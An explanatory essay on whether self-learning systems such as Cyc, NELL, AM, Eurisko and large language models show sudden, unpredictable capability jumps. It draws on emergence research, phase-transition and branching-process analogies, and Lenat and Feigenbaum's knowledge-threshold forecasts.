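# Do systems that learn from text on their own make sudden, unpredictable jumps in capability?

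## What counts as a self-learning system and what counts as a jump

A self-learning system is a computer program that adds to its own knowledge from text, with little or no human labelling or data entry. Examples range from databases of facts gathered from web pages to the language models behind today's chatbots. A capability jump is a large rise in what a system can do that follows a small rise in some input, such as the number of facts it stores, the size of the model or the amount of training. Some researchers expect such jumps or report having observed them. Others think abilities grow gradually or level off, and suspect that many reported jumps come from the way people measure ability. The disagreement matters in practice because a developer who can predict an ability can test for it and prepare before release.

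The question is hard to answer partly because "jump" has several meanings. It can mean a steep rise on a graph, a change that was impossible to forecast, or a system producing an idea no person had had before. Any of these can happen without the others.

### Where each kind of system keeps its facts

A knowledge base is a store of statements about the world that a program can look up and reason from. Each statement usually has a subject, a relation and an object. Weikum, Razniewski and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Knowledge*, give the example ⟨Bob Dylan, type, singer-songwriter⟩. W3C, the body that sets web standards, calls such statements triples. Some knowledge bases attach dates to triples, for example to show that Dylan was married to Sara Lownds only from 1965 to 1977.

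Rules let a program go beyond what it has stored. Suppose the store holds ⟨Michael Jordan, plays for, Chicago Bulls⟩ and ⟨Chicago Bulls, plays sport, basketball⟩. Now add one rule:

*If x plays for team z, and team z plays sport y, then x plays sport y.*

NELL is a self-learning system because it finds rules by mining the facts it has already gathered from the web. One such rule, which *Never Ending Learning* by Mitchell and Betteridge lists with a confidence of 0.93, lets NELL derive ⟨Michael Jordan, plays sport, basketball⟩ even if nobody entered that fact and no web page stated it. Cyc was not self-learning in this way, because people wrote its knowledge base by hand.

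A language model is a program that predicts text, and it has no such list of statements. Four terms recur in any account of one:

- Parameters are the adjustable numbers, often billions of them, that turn the input text into a prediction.
- Tokens are the units of text that the model predicts, each a word or a piece of a word.
- Training loss is the average penalty for the model's predictions on its training text, where the penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next.
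- A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers.

If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.25 after the first five words of "The capital of France is Paris", the penalty, or loss, is about 1.39; at 0.9 it is about 0.11. Training repeatedly adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the loss across an enormous amount of text. Eventually the model completes the sentence correctly, but it has no single entry for Paris that an engineer could find and read. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this implicit knowledge and cites studies in which such knowledge could be recalled in only one direction, or was hard to retrieve unless the training text had presented it in diverse forms.

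Because of this difference in storage, researchers can count the triples in a knowledge base directly but have to infer a language model's facts from its benchmark answers. Whether they find a jump can therefore depend on which benchmark and scoring rule they choose.

An agent combines the two designs. It consists of a language model and the prompts, tools, memory and control loop around it. Some agents use the model to fill an external store. If a user writes "I've moved from Leeds to York", the agent might extract ⟨user, lives in, York⟩, save it, and mark the older triple about Leeds as out of date. Gao and colleagues list several such systems, including Mem0, which extracts and merges facts from conversations, and Zep, which tracks when each fact was true.

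Agents can also reorganise what they store. *LLM-Empowered Knowledge Graph Construction* (Bian, 2025) describes EDC (Extract–Define–Canonicalize), a method in which a language model extracts statements from text freely, defines the relations it has used, and then brings them into one common scheme. This can merge "works at" and "is employed by" into a single relation, so that a rule that mentions one also applies to facts recorded under the other. Gao and colleagues cite one automatically built graph with more than 900 million nodes, drawn from over 50 million documents. They also complain that most agents' stores do little more than accumulate and retrieve entries. Whether an agent reorganises its store or only adds to it, it may gain abilities while its language model's parameters stay the same, so a study that tracks only model size would miss the change.

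None of these systems learns entirely alone. People choose the training text and write many of the example tasks that developers later use to tune a language model. "Little or no human labelling" therefore covers a range, and anyone who claims that a system made a sudden jump in capability by itself has to state how much human help it had.

### Sharp, forecastable, new

Suppose, in the sports rule example, that a knowledge base lists 25 players of a team but not the team's sport. When the program adds the triple ⟨team, plays sport, ice hockey⟩, it can derive 25 new conclusions at once. The change is sharp because a single added fact produced it. It is also predictable, because anyone who inspected the rule and the list of players could have worked out the number in advance. People learn nothing new from it, since every supporter of the team already knew its sport.

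Much of the writing on language models links sharpness and unpredictability by definition. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) count an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They conclude that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. They borrow the physics term "phase transition" for a dramatic change in behaviour that an observer of smaller systems would not have foreseen. A 2025 survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, also treats unpredictability as inherent in emergence.

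In physics, a phase transition is a change in a system's overall behaviour at a threshold, the value of some input at which the change happens. The change is sharper in larger systems. A cluster of a few dozen molecules, unlike a kettle of water, has no exact boiling point. At sea-level pressure, water changes at 100 °C from a liquid to a vapour that takes up about 1,600 times the volume. A phase transition need not be a surprise, and engineers can look this one up in a table. Harvey's *Thermodynamic Properties of Water* lists the density of water and steam along the boiling curve, by temperature and by pressure. At an altitude of 1,905 metres the threshold falls to 93.4 °C, which is also known in advance.

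Someone who has never seen water boil could still forecast its boiling point from two measurements of water that shows no sign of boiling. Water boils when its vapour pressure, the pressure of the vapour in balance with the liquid, equals the pressure of the air around it. Vapour pressure rises smoothly with temperature, from 12.3 kilopascals at 50 °C to 31.2 at 70 °C. By the Clausius–Clapeyron relation, a standard result in thermodynamics, the logarithm of vapour pressure is nearly a straight line when plotted against one divided by the absolute temperature. A line through those two measurements reaches the sea-level air pressure of 101.3 kilopascals at about 99.3 °C, which is less than a degree below the actual boiling point.

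Now suppose the observer had recorded only the share of the water that had boiled away. The readings would be zero at 50 °C and at 70 °C, and extrapolating them to 100 °C would naturally give zero again. The observer could have predicted the boiling from the temperature readings but not from these. So the claim that nobody can predict an ability "by extrapolating" is incomplete unless it specifies which quantity was extrapolated. A capability jump is unpredictable in the strong sense only if no earlier measurement would have given its timing or its size.

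It is much easier to show that nobody did forecast a jump. Word in Context is a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing on it. Wei and colleagues recount that GPT-3's developers suspected the model's architecture or training objective and suggested training a differently built model of similar size. PaLM, a later model with 540 billion parameters, scored above chance without such a redesign, so the developers had drawn the wrong conclusion from the flat results.

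It is harder to say whether another measurement would have allowed a better forecast. Wei and colleagues looked for a smoother quantity by computing the loss on the correct answers for six other tasks. They found that it improved even in small models whose benchmark scores were near chance. This was a partial success, but it did not enable them to predict the scale at which the scores would rise, which a forecaster needs to know.

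A sudden jump in capability does not show that a system has produced an original idea, so novelty needs separate evidence. A model that suddenly begins to add three-digit numbers has gained an ability that is new to it but not to people. A system that improves slowly and predictably could still suggest a hypothesis that no chemist had considered. Gao and colleagues name two ways to mistake an output for a discovery. The model may have memorised it from its training text, or the system may have tried so many candidates that some look valid by chance. To establish that an idea is new to people, someone has to search existing writing and then test whether the idea is correct.

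### What the horizontal axis does to a jump

A jump is a steep stretch on a graph, and its steepness depends on what the horizontal axis measures. Boiling water is an example. Heating a kilogram of water from 20 °C to 100 °C takes about 335 kilojoules, and turning it all to steam takes another 2,260, based on figures from Oregon State University. UCF's *Liquids and Solids*, a chemistry textbook chapter, explains that the temperature stays at 100 °C as long as any liquid remains. The share of water boiled away therefore jumps from zero to 100% at 100 °C when plotted against temperature, but rises in a straight line from 335 to 2,595 kilojoules when plotted against heat added.

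A jump in a learning system's capability could be measured against the number of facts stored, the number of parameters, the amount of training computation, the steps of a single training run, or calendar time. These quantities do not always increase together. Gopher and Chinchilla, two language models from 2021 and 2022, used similar amounts of training computation, but Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters. On MMLU, a benchmark of 57 tests in subjects from mathematics to law, Wei and colleagues place the rise above guessing in a fairly narrow band of training computation, 3 to 5 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. The same models range from 70 billion to 280 billion parameters, so the threshold is much vaguer in parameters than in computation. Neither threshold is a fixed property of the ability, since better training data can lower both.

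How sudden a rise looks also depends on the scale of the axis. Researchers usually plot model size logarithmically, so that every tenfold increase takes up the same width. The step between the versions of PaLM with 62 billion and 540 billion parameters takes up slightly less than one such width. On a linear axis that ends at 540 billion, it would take up almost nine-tenths of the axis, and the rise on Word in Context would look like a gentle slope.

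Wei and colleagues had no PaLM model between 62 billion and 540 billion parameters, so their results fit a steady climb that began soon after 62 billion just as well as a sudden jump at 500 billion. Testing more sizes would settle the question, but each size requires a full training run. By contrast, developers can save copies of one model as often as they like while it learns, so a single run is a better place to look for a sharp change.

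Most people see progress against calendar time, which is the most misleading axis. If a laboratory's best internal model gains two percentage points a month on a benchmark, and the laboratory releases a model twice a year, the public sees no change for six months, then a twelve-point jump, and the pattern repeats. These jumps come entirely from the release schedule, and longer gaps between releases would make them larger. A real discontinuity between two releases would look the same, so release dates cannot show whether the underlying progress was steady or sudden.

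### Three views

Researchers' expectations about self-learning systems fall into three broad views, and each could hold for some systems and some axes while failing for others.

One view is that learning takes off past a threshold, because each new fact or idea makes others easier to reach. The threshold is a reproduction ratio of one. Above it, each new fact or idea leads on average to more than one other, so growth sustains itself.

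Another possibility is that learning levels off as the easy facts run out, errors pile up, and the model approaches its capacity, the amount of information its parameters can store. The system may keep improving for a long time, but each addition helps less than the one before unless people supply something from outside.

Sceptics argue that the jumps come from the scoring. An all-or-nothing score gives no credit for a partly correct answer, so it can make steady improvement look like a sudden leap. *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports the finding behind this view, that the same learning process can look abrupt under one metric and continuous under another. Wei and colleagues object that jumps also appear on classification tasks, where partial credit is not the issue.

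## The case for a threshold past which learning takes off

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing discussed an objection to thinking machines that Ada Lovelace had raised in 1842. She had written that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a planned mechanical computer, could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing said that such a machine would respond briefly to an idea put into it and then fall quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. He also compared the machine to an atomic pile, the term then used for a nuclear reactor. A neutron entering a small pile from outside causes a disturbance that dies away, but if the pile is large enough, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile.

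Turing thought most human minds were below the critical size, so an idea presented to one produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. In a small proportion of minds, he thought, a single idea can grow into a whole theory of secondary, tertiary and more remote ideas. He asked whether anyone could build a machine that does the same. He described this part of his argument as "recitations tending to produce belief" and did not claim to have proved that such a machine was possible.

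### One idea leading to another

Mathematicians call this kind of chain a branching process. Suppose each idea leads on average to R further ideas, where R is the reproduction ratio. One injected idea then leads to R ideas in the first round, R² in the second and R³ in the third. If R is below 1, the rounds shrink, and the total, including the original idea, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

The total is 2 ideas at R = 0.5, 10 at R = 0.9 and 100 at R = 0.99. The same increase in R therefore adds far more ideas near the threshold. Raising R by 0.09 takes the total from 1.67 to 1.96 if R starts at 0.40, and from 10 to 100 if it starts at 0.90.

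If R is above 1, each round is on average larger than the one before, and the chain can continue forever. It can also die out early if the first idea happens to lead nowhere. If the number of follow-up ideas follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, a chain with R = 1.1 still dies out about 82% of the time. But a system that received 20 separate ideas at the same R would have a 98% chance of starting at least one endless chain.

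The long-run outcome changes completely at R = 1, but someone watching a system cross that line might not notice. After ten rounds, one idea has grown to an average of about 10.5 ideas at R = 0.99 and 11.6 at R = 1.01. By 500 rounds the gap is obvious, with average totals of about 99 and 14,500.

A researcher could also predict this threshold before the system reaches it. If each injected idea yields 5 ideas in all, R is 0.8. If the total later rises to 10, R has reached 0.9, and another increase of 0.1 would bring it to 1. Nuclear engineers use the same reasoning when they load a reactor. They plot the inverse of the neutron count against the amount of fuel and extend the line to zero to predict the critical point.

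In a reactor, R rises with size because a smaller share of the neutrons escapes through the surface. Turing's comparison does not explain why R would rise in a learning system. Anyone who expects learning to take off has to name something that grows and show that it makes further ideas easier to reach.

### What a program has to know

In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) proposed that this something is knowledge. Douglas Lenat led the Cyc project at MCC, a research company. Edward Feigenbaum, at Stanford University, had helped build Dendral, a program that worked out the structure of molecules. Both believed their field had put too much effort into clever reasoning methods and too little into giving programs facts to reason about.

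According to their Knowledge Principle, a program performs a complex task well mainly because of its specific knowledge of the subject, including facts, concepts, methods and rules of thumb. They argued that little of this knowledge can be made general enough to apply across subjects without losing most of its power. Finding a solution by search often takes a lot of computation, while storing one for later use takes little.

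They then drew a graph of a program's performance on one task against the amount it knows, and marked three thresholds on it:

- The well-formedness threshold is the minimum knowledge needed even to state the task properly.
- The competence threshold is the level of a typical practitioner. Up to this point, each added piece of knowledge brings a greater payoff than the one before.
- The total expert threshold is the point at which the program can handle almost all the rare cases as well. Knowledge added beyond it is of even less use.

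They estimated that for many practical tasks, a program needs only 50 to 1,000 if–then rules to reach competence, and about as many again to get most of the way to total expertise.

This curve bends upwards at first and then flattens, which implies that learning on any single task will level off. It also has no sudden jump. "An ever greater payoff" describes a slope that gets steeper, and a program could climb it one rule at a time.

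Lenat and Feigenbaum's main numerical evidence came from Dendral. The program had to find every possible arrangement of atoms with the formula C₂₀H₄₃N, and each new source of chemical knowledge left it fewer candidates to consider.

| Source of knowledge | Candidates left | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| Topology (limits of three-dimensional space) | 42,867,912 | – |
| Valences (how many bonds each atom forms) | 14,715,814 | 2.9 |
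| Rules of thumb for mass spectra | 1,284,792 | 11.5 |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 | 1.2 |
| Rules for nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) | 1 | 1,074,648 |

The position of the apparent jump in the last row depends on the order of the rows. Suppose each source rules out the same share of candidates whenever the program applies it. Applying the NMR rules straight after topology would then have cut 42.9 million candidates to about 40, leaving few for the other sources to rule out, and the same knowledge would have shown sharply diminishing returns. NMR is also an extra measurement of the sample, so the last step gave the program new data as well as new rules.

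Lenat and Feigenbaum used the table to show that knowledge can replace search, and it is much better evidence for that. They noted that a blind search without the chemistry would have had to run 43 million times faster to finish as quickly.

### Why knowledge might make learning faster

The first expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to one kind of problem, failed abruptly outside their subject. In Lenat and Feigenbaum's example, a program for diagnosing skin diseases might decide that a ten-year-old car with reddish spots had measles. People fail more gradually. An engineer repairing an unfamiliar circuit can fall back on general knowledge of electronics, or think of the circuit as water pipes and look for a leak.

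Lenat and Feigenbaum generalised from such cases. Their Breadth Hypothesis is that to cope with the unexpected, a problem solver often has to fall back on more general knowledge or draw an analogy with specific knowledge from a distant field. They called it a hypothesis because they had less hard evidence for it than for the Knowledge Principle.

The Knowledge Principle suggests a take-off because learning is itself a task. If the principle applies to learning too, a program that knows little should learn slowly. Lenat and Feigenbaum used this to explain the limits of two of Lenat's earlier programs. AM applied a few hundred rules of thumb to about 100 simple mathematical concepts, and Eurisko ran for several thousand hours of processor time in half a dozen fields. Both eventually stopped making progress. Lenat and Feigenbaum compared them to a campfire that dies because it is too small,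 and too far from the nearest trees, to start a major blaze. The comparison resembles Turing's pile, but they also claimed that the fuel is knowledge.

Human infants are an obvious objection, since they seem to start with no knowledge and still learn a great deal, though it takes them years. Lenat and Feigenbaum replied that the newborn brain has evolved structures suited to learning simple facts about the world, and that the senses filter what reaches it.

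*CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) describes several ways existing entries could help with adding new ones. The first is "copy and edit", in which a person who wants to add a concept finds a similar one, copies it and changes the details. The more entries there are, the more likely one is to be a close match. Once the Cyc team had described transport in general, they could quickly add evaporation, the movement of rain clouds and rain itself, because each moves water from one place to another.

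They expected Cyc to do part of this work by analogy. In one of their examples, the system stores an analogy between medicine and warfare, in which infection corresponds to invasion and drugs to weapons. It also has a military rule about using infiltrators to undermine an enemy from within, but no medical equivalent. The system could propose the missing medical rule and make most of the substitutions itself.

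Reading depends on prior knowledge as well. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) compared "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence" with the same sentence using "advocated" in place of "feared". The grammar is identical, but "they" means the police in the first and the demonstrators in the second. A reader needs to know something about police and demonstrators to tell which. A program without that knowledge would extract false facts from the text, so it could not use reading to acquire the knowledge it lacked. Lenat concluded that people would have to type in the first million or so statements by hand.

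### Three rates of learning

Lenat and Feigenbaum summed up their argument in a second graph. It plots how fast a system can learn more against how much it already knows, with a curve for each of three methods.

People hand-code entries at a fairly constant rate. That rate might fall slightly as the store grows, because related concepts take longer to find, or rise slightly, because there are more entries to copy. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought only trying to build the store would settle which effect was stronger.

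Learning from language is impractical for a system that knows very little, but becomes faster than hand-coding once the system knows enough to understand what it reads. Learning by discovery starts slowest and keeps accelerating. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought every program written by then, including AM and Eurisko, knew so little that its learning curve was almost flat.

A vertical line on the right of the graph marks F, the frontier of human knowledge. Past F, nobody can type in the next fact or write it down for the system to read, so the rates for hand-coding and language drop to zero and the system can learn only by discovery.

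The graph led directly to a three-stage research programme, for which Lenat and Feigenbaum allowed three decades. People would first build a large, broad knowledge base by hand. The system would then read texts and absorb databases, and finally do its own research to go beyond the frontier of human knowledge. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that the first stage would require a little under a million frames (structured entries, each describing one concept), 200 person-years of work, $50 million and about ten years. That is equivalent to 20 people each adding about 5,000 frames a year, at about $50 a frame.

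Turing made a similar estimate in 1950, that about 60 people working steadily for 50 years could write a program able to pass for a human in conversation. He found this too slow, and suggested building a simple program like a child's mind and then educating it. *When Will Machines Learn?* (Lenat, 1989) also considered this route, with the program given a robot body and sent to kindergarten. The Cyc team chose instead to "prime the pump" by typing in what everybody knows.

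Lenat and Feigenbaum supported the figure of a million with estimates made in different ways. The Cyc project's estimate was 900,000, from 30,000 encyclopedia articles at 30 frames each. The artificial intelligence pioneer Marvin Minsky had suggested that people form four long-term memories an hour from birth to adulthood, which gives 800,000 over the 200,000 hours that Lenat and Feigenbaum counted. Frames and memories are different units, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks.

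They also estimated that a system would need 20 to 50% of this common knowledge before it became useful. They reasoned that if good analogies are spread evenly among concepts, a system must hold 30% of all concepts to have a 30% chance of already holding the right one for an analogy. But on that assumption the chance rises in direct proportion to the knowledge, so a system with 31% is only slightly more likely to have the right concept than one with 29%. The calculation gives a level at which a system might be worth using, but no reason to expect learning to work differently past that level.

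Lenat and Feigenbaum ended with a list of their claims, ordered from most to least certain. The need for specific knowledge came first, and they said there was "overwhelming evidence" for it. The claim that learning by reading and then by discovery would overtake hand-coding came second to last, just above the timetable.

### The forecasts

The Cyc team made predictions that others could check, which is rare in arguments about take-off. In the autumn of 1985, the average encyclopedia article required dozens of new common-sense entries. Lenat and colleagues guessed that the number would fall to about 0.1 per article after the first few thousand articles. If it did not, they said, they would need new tools and perhaps a new way of organising the knowledge.

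They were less specific about the threshold itself. They wrote that if Cyc failed to improve other programs connected to it, Cyc might not yet have passed the "knee of the curve". Any disappointing result can be explained this way until someone states where the knee is.

In 1989, Lenat predicted when Cyc would reach such a threshold. Cyc then had about half a million entries, and he expected it to have about 5 million by mid-1990 and 50 million by the end of 1994. He thought that at roughly that point it would become cost-effective to let the system learn mostly on its own from online texts. He jokingly gave the exact date as September 1, 1994.

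In November 1995, after a person-century of work, Cyc's knowledge base had about a million hand-written axioms. Lenat had intended a million to be the "critical mass" at which, from the mid-1990s, learning from language and machine learning would take over. He now wrote that the project was "moving toward the transition point", and placed his hopes in the next ten years. Eleven years later, *Common Sense Reasoning* (Panton, Matuszek and colleagues, 2006), a retrospective by Cyc's developers, still said that people had to craft Cyc's knowledge by hand. It repeated the principle that a system learns at the fringes of what it already knows. Liu, in *Cyc*, reports that the crossover has still not come after 40 years of work and 30 million rules.

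The moving dates do not refute the principle that knowledge helps learning, because the threshold may be higher than Lenat thought. It is also hard to say how far short of the forecast Cyc was in 1995, since an "entry" in 1989 and an "axiom" in 1995 may be different units. Lenat called the exact number of assertions a red herring. Cyc had about a thousand occupations, and one general rule that different occupations rarely overlap made around a million separate rules, such as "surgeons are rarely masons", unnecessary. A knowledge store can therefore become much more useful while its count barely changes, or the reverse. A threshold given as a number of facts means little unless the size and generality of the facts stay the same.

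### How strong the feedback has to be

Lenat and Feigenbaum drew their curves without numbers. They pointed out that anyone could integrate the curves over time to see how the total amount known would grow. A simple equation shows what the answer depends on:

dK/dt = cKᵖ

Here K is the amount known and dK/dt is how fast it grows. The constant c sets the overall pace, and p measures how strongly existing knowledge speeds up learning. At p = 0, existing knowledge has no effect on the rate, as with hand-coding at a constant rate.

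Each system in the table below starts with 100,000 facts and initially gains 10,000 facts a year. The table shows how long each doubling of the store takes.

| p | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years |
| 0.5 | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 16.6 years |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years |
| 2 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years |

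If p is below 1, K eventually grows as a power of time, in proportion to t^(1/(1−p)), and each doubling takes longer than the last. At p = 1 growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If p is above 1, the doublings come faster and faster, and K becomes infinite after a finite time,

T = 1/((p − 1)cK₀ᵖ⁻¹)

where K₀ is the starting amount. In the bottom row of the table, T is ten years. No real store can become infinite, so something outside the equation must slow the growth before then.

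Lenat's slogan in 1989 was "The more you know, the more (and faster) you can learn". This is true for every p above 0, including values too low to produce anything people would call a take-off. He also reported that each new fact took less and less work to enter, which is also consistent with any positive p. The case for take-off therefore needs evidence that p is at least 1, and there are informal arguments for and against this.

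One such argument starts from pairs of facts. Lenat and Feigenbaum noted that a million entries allow a trillion one-step inferences that each combine two entries, though they called the figure an oversimplification. If every pair had the same small chance of yielding something new each year, p would be 2. But if learning happens only at the fringe of existing knowledge, the store might grow like a ball that gains material at its surface. A ball's surface area grows as the two-thirds power of its volume, so p would be 2/3. Such a system would learn more every year, but each doubling would take longer than the last. Researchers can now look for this kind of feedback directly in language models that train on their own output.

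Even with feedback as strong as p = 2, the store grows continuously. Its growth is also predictable in principle, because 1/K falls in a straight line and two exact measurements of a system known to have p = 2 would give the date it reaches zero. But p is hard to find early enough, so a forecaster could miss a take-off even though the growth is smooth. After one year, the systems in the table with p = 0.5, 1 and 2 have about 110,300, 110,500 and 111,100 facts, and few people could count facts precisely enough to tell them apart. After nine years, they have about 210,000, 246,000 and 1,000,000.

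The equation also has no threshold in K. If p is 2, a system with ten facts will eventually take off, just much later than one with a million. To get a campfire that can go out, the model needs some way to lose knowledge, for instance because facts go out of date:

dK/dt = cK² − mK

where m is the share of facts lost each year. The threshold is now K = m/c. Below it the store dwindles, and above it the store runs away. If a tenth of the facts go out of date each year, a system that starts 50% above the threshold takes about 11 years to run away, and one that starts 1% above it takes about 46. Growth is slowest just past the threshold, so crossing it would look like stagnation.

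Lenat and Feigenbaum's crossovers would also be gradual. Reading and hand-coding are equally fast where their curves meet, so a team that switched methods at that point would see no immediate change in pace. The only sudden changes on their graph are the drops to zero at the frontier.

Lenat and Feigenbaum did not predict what happens past the frontier, which is the part that matters most to anyone who expects a machine to go beyond human knowledge. Their graph shows discovery accelerating throughout, but they wrote that only a program that had crossed the frontier would reveal whether the curve then slopes up or down. Their remark about parallel computers gives one reason to expect a limit. A million people working on a cure for cancer would not find one in a fifth of a second, because each experiment takes months or years and its results determine which experiments to do next. A system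 that knew everything people know could choose its experiments better, but it would still have to wait for the results.

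## The case that self-learning systems level off

AM and Eurisko are also the oldest evidence that self-learning systems level off. Both discovery programs stalled, which Lenat and Feigenbaum compared to a campfire dying out. On this view, stalling is normal because a self-learning system relies on the rules, examples and text that people gave it at the start, and it slows down as it uses them up.

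### How AM ran out of discoveries

AM (Automated Mathematician) was Lenat's doctoral project and dates from 1976. It had no data to learn from. According to *The Nature of Heuristics* (Lenat, 1982), it started with 115 concepts from set theory and 243 heuristics, which are rules of thumb that suggest what to try next. Each concept had about 20 slots for things like examples, generalisations and conjectures, and AM's first tasks, about 2,000 of them, were to fill these slots. It ranked the tasks by the reasons for doing them, took the top one and ran the heuristics that applied. A heuristic could fill a slot, add a task to the list or define a new concept.

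AM got from sets to numbers by loosening a test for equality. While looking for examples of equal sets, it tested random pairs and found that hardly any were equal. One of its heuristics was to define a looser test when a test almost always fails. The equality test took an element from the first set, checked that the second set also contained it, removed it from both, and repeated until both sets were empty. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) describes how AM loosened this test by leaving out the check. The new test removed any element from each set in turn and answered "yes" only if both sets ran out together. It therefore tested whether two sets had the same number of elements, which led AM to the concept of number.

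Another heuristic was to look for inputs that give a function extreme results. Applying it to the function that lists a number's divisors led to the numbers with exactly two divisors, which are the primes.

In its longest run, one hour of processor time, AM defined about 200 new concepts. Lenat judged about half of them reasonable, because mathematicians already knew them or because AM had found an interesting regularity in them. That is a very high success rate, since he estimated that combining concepts blindly would give 100²⁰ possible definitions, almost all of them worthless. AM got as far as Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

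AM then got stuck. A heuristic attached to one concept also applied to all the more specific concepts below it. To find heuristics for twin primes, AM had to go back through primes, divisors, multiplication and addition to the union of sets, which had only a few, none of them about arithmetic. AM began to produce useless definitions, such as the set of numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat then added a few dozen concepts from plane geometry, and the same thing soon happened. Heuristics written specially for geometry delayed the problem.

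In the 2025 essay on Cyc, Liu reports the rule of thumb that Lenat took from this experience. Each interesting discovery depended on about 24 heuristics, and each heuristic contributed to about 24 discoveries. With N heuristics and D discoveries, the number of pairings between them is both 24N and 24D, so D equals N. Any other number in place of 24 would give the same result. The rule's main claim is that a heuristic stops contributing to discoveries after a limited number of uses.

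AM had 243 heuristics and produced about 200 new concepts, which fits the rule that N heuristics give N discoveries. But Lenat also counted every entry AM made in a slot and got about 30,000 "micro-discoveries", more than 120 per heuristic. The rule therefore holds only if someone first decides which discoveries are worth counting.

The same run also gives an estimate of the reproduction ratio, R. AM turned its 115 starting concepts into about 315, or 2.7 for each one. If the starting concepts count as ideas put in from outside, the formula 1/(1 − R) puts R at about 0.63, or 0.47 counting only the reasonable concepts. Both are well below the threshold of 1. These are averages over the whole run, though, and AM was much more productive near set theory than far from it, so its R may have been above 1 for a while. A chain of ideas can grow at first and still die out if it reaches subjects that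 its rules do not cover.

It is also unclear how much of AM's success came from its heuristics. According to Liu, Ritchie and Hanna objected in 1984 that Lenat's description was too vague for anyone to rebuild the program, and Lenat never published the code. Lenat and his colleague John Seely Brown later admitted that the code for simple-sounding notions such as "similar to" contained a good deal of mathematical guidance. Haase remarks in *Discovery Systems* that AM had made superintelligent machines seem close, but no generation of automated mathematicians followed.

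### What Eurisko changed

Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, traced AM's limit to its inability to find new heuristics for the fields it entered. Lenat had what looked like an easy remedy, which was to have the program explore heuristics just as it explored sets and numbers. Eurisko, AM's successor, stored heuristics in the same format as other concepts, so it could use them to examine and alter one another.

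This turned out to be much harder than he had expected, and *EURISKO* explains why. AM's concepts were short programs in Lisp, a programming language closely related to mathematics, and a small change often produced another meaningful piece of mathematics. But a heuristic written in Lisp was a large block of code, and small changes almost always made it useless or harmful. Lenat therefore designed a language that split each heuristic into dozens of labelled slots for its conditions, its actions and its record so far. Changing one slot usually produced a rule that at least made sense. Lenat wrote in 1982 that people had added 25 heuristics about heuristics since Eurisko's development, and that Eurisko had produced more than 300.

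Eurisko's best-known success was in the wargame Traveller, in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. The rules fill more than a hundred pages. Lenat added 146 concepts for the game by hand, and Eurisko tested designs in simulated battles. Its fleet won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a new fleet. The writer George Johnson reports that most opponents surrendered within minutes and that Lenat had never played the game before the tournament.

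The winning design was new to the game's experts. According to Liu, the game's designers had built a mathematical model of it that favoured about 20 enormous ships, and most entrants came up with something similar. Eurisko's 1981 fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and loaded with small missiles. But Eurisko had help from Lenat, who looked through its results each morning, deleted heuristics he thought were bad and added others. He credited himself with 60% of the victory and the program with 40%.

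Eurisko levelled off too, even in this game. As it ran out of things to try, its list of Traveller tasks shrank over several days, until the program merged the list back into its general list for games. Lenat had also allowed Eurisko to rewrite the code that controlled it, which always led to bugs. The heuristics about heuristics also stopped being useful, each after about a dozen uses by Liu's account. Lenat concluded that he could expect about 1,000 discoveries from writing 100 heuristics, and about 1,000 heuristics and 10,000 discoveries from writing 100 heuristics about heuristics.

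If each step brings a tenfold gain, 100 rules about heuristics produce 1,000 heuristics, which produce 10,000 discoveries about ships or numbers. Growth stops there because a discovery about ships does not produce a new rule about heuristics. The tenfold gain is therefore not a reproduction ratio of 10, which would make growth explosive. Another hand-written layer on top would raise the final output to 100,000, but growth would then stop again. Growth sustains itself only if the output feeds back into the top layer. Eurisko's design allowed this, since any heuristic could in principle work on any other, but in practice the feedback died out.

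### Rules without reasons

One explanation for why heuristics wear out is that the programs had no record of why their rules worked. Lenat gives the example of a program with three rules, which recommend lime for spills of sulphuric, acetic and hydrochloric acid. The lime runs out, and the nearest substitute is lye. If the program replaces "lime" with "lye" throughout, the rules for acetic and hydrochloric acid still work, because lime only had to neutralise those acids. The rule for sulphuric acid fails because lime also forms an insoluble compound with that acid, which settles out of the water, while the compound that lye forms dissolves.

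A program that stored the reason with each rule could make the substitution only where it is safe. A program without those reasons has to change rules blindly and test the results, which takes a lot of work. Lenat estimated that testing a rule takes about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept, because each trial may require a dozen new concepts to try the rule on.

Eurisko once arrived at a good rule for the wrong reason. In its simulated battles, ships with energy guns kept losing. The program lowered its rating for these guns, which cannot hit anything at long range, and formed the rule that a weapon useless at one range is probably not worth having in large numbers. Lenat thought the rule was sensible, but it did not explain the losses. The ships lost because their opponents could carry enough armour to be immune to energy guns, and after a while nearly all of them did.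 If the organisers had made armour more expensive, energy guns might have become worth buying, but the rule would still have counted against them.

Better reasons would not remove every limit, because a program can learn only from a source that gives it answers. Lenat imagined a program that investigates physics inside a simulator built on Newton's laws. It could run any number of experiments and never discover relativity, because the simulator has no relativistic effects. He thought a program could experiment directly only in fields where the experiments run entirely on a computer, such as mathematics, games and programming. In molecular biology, it would have to wait for a person to carry out each experiment.

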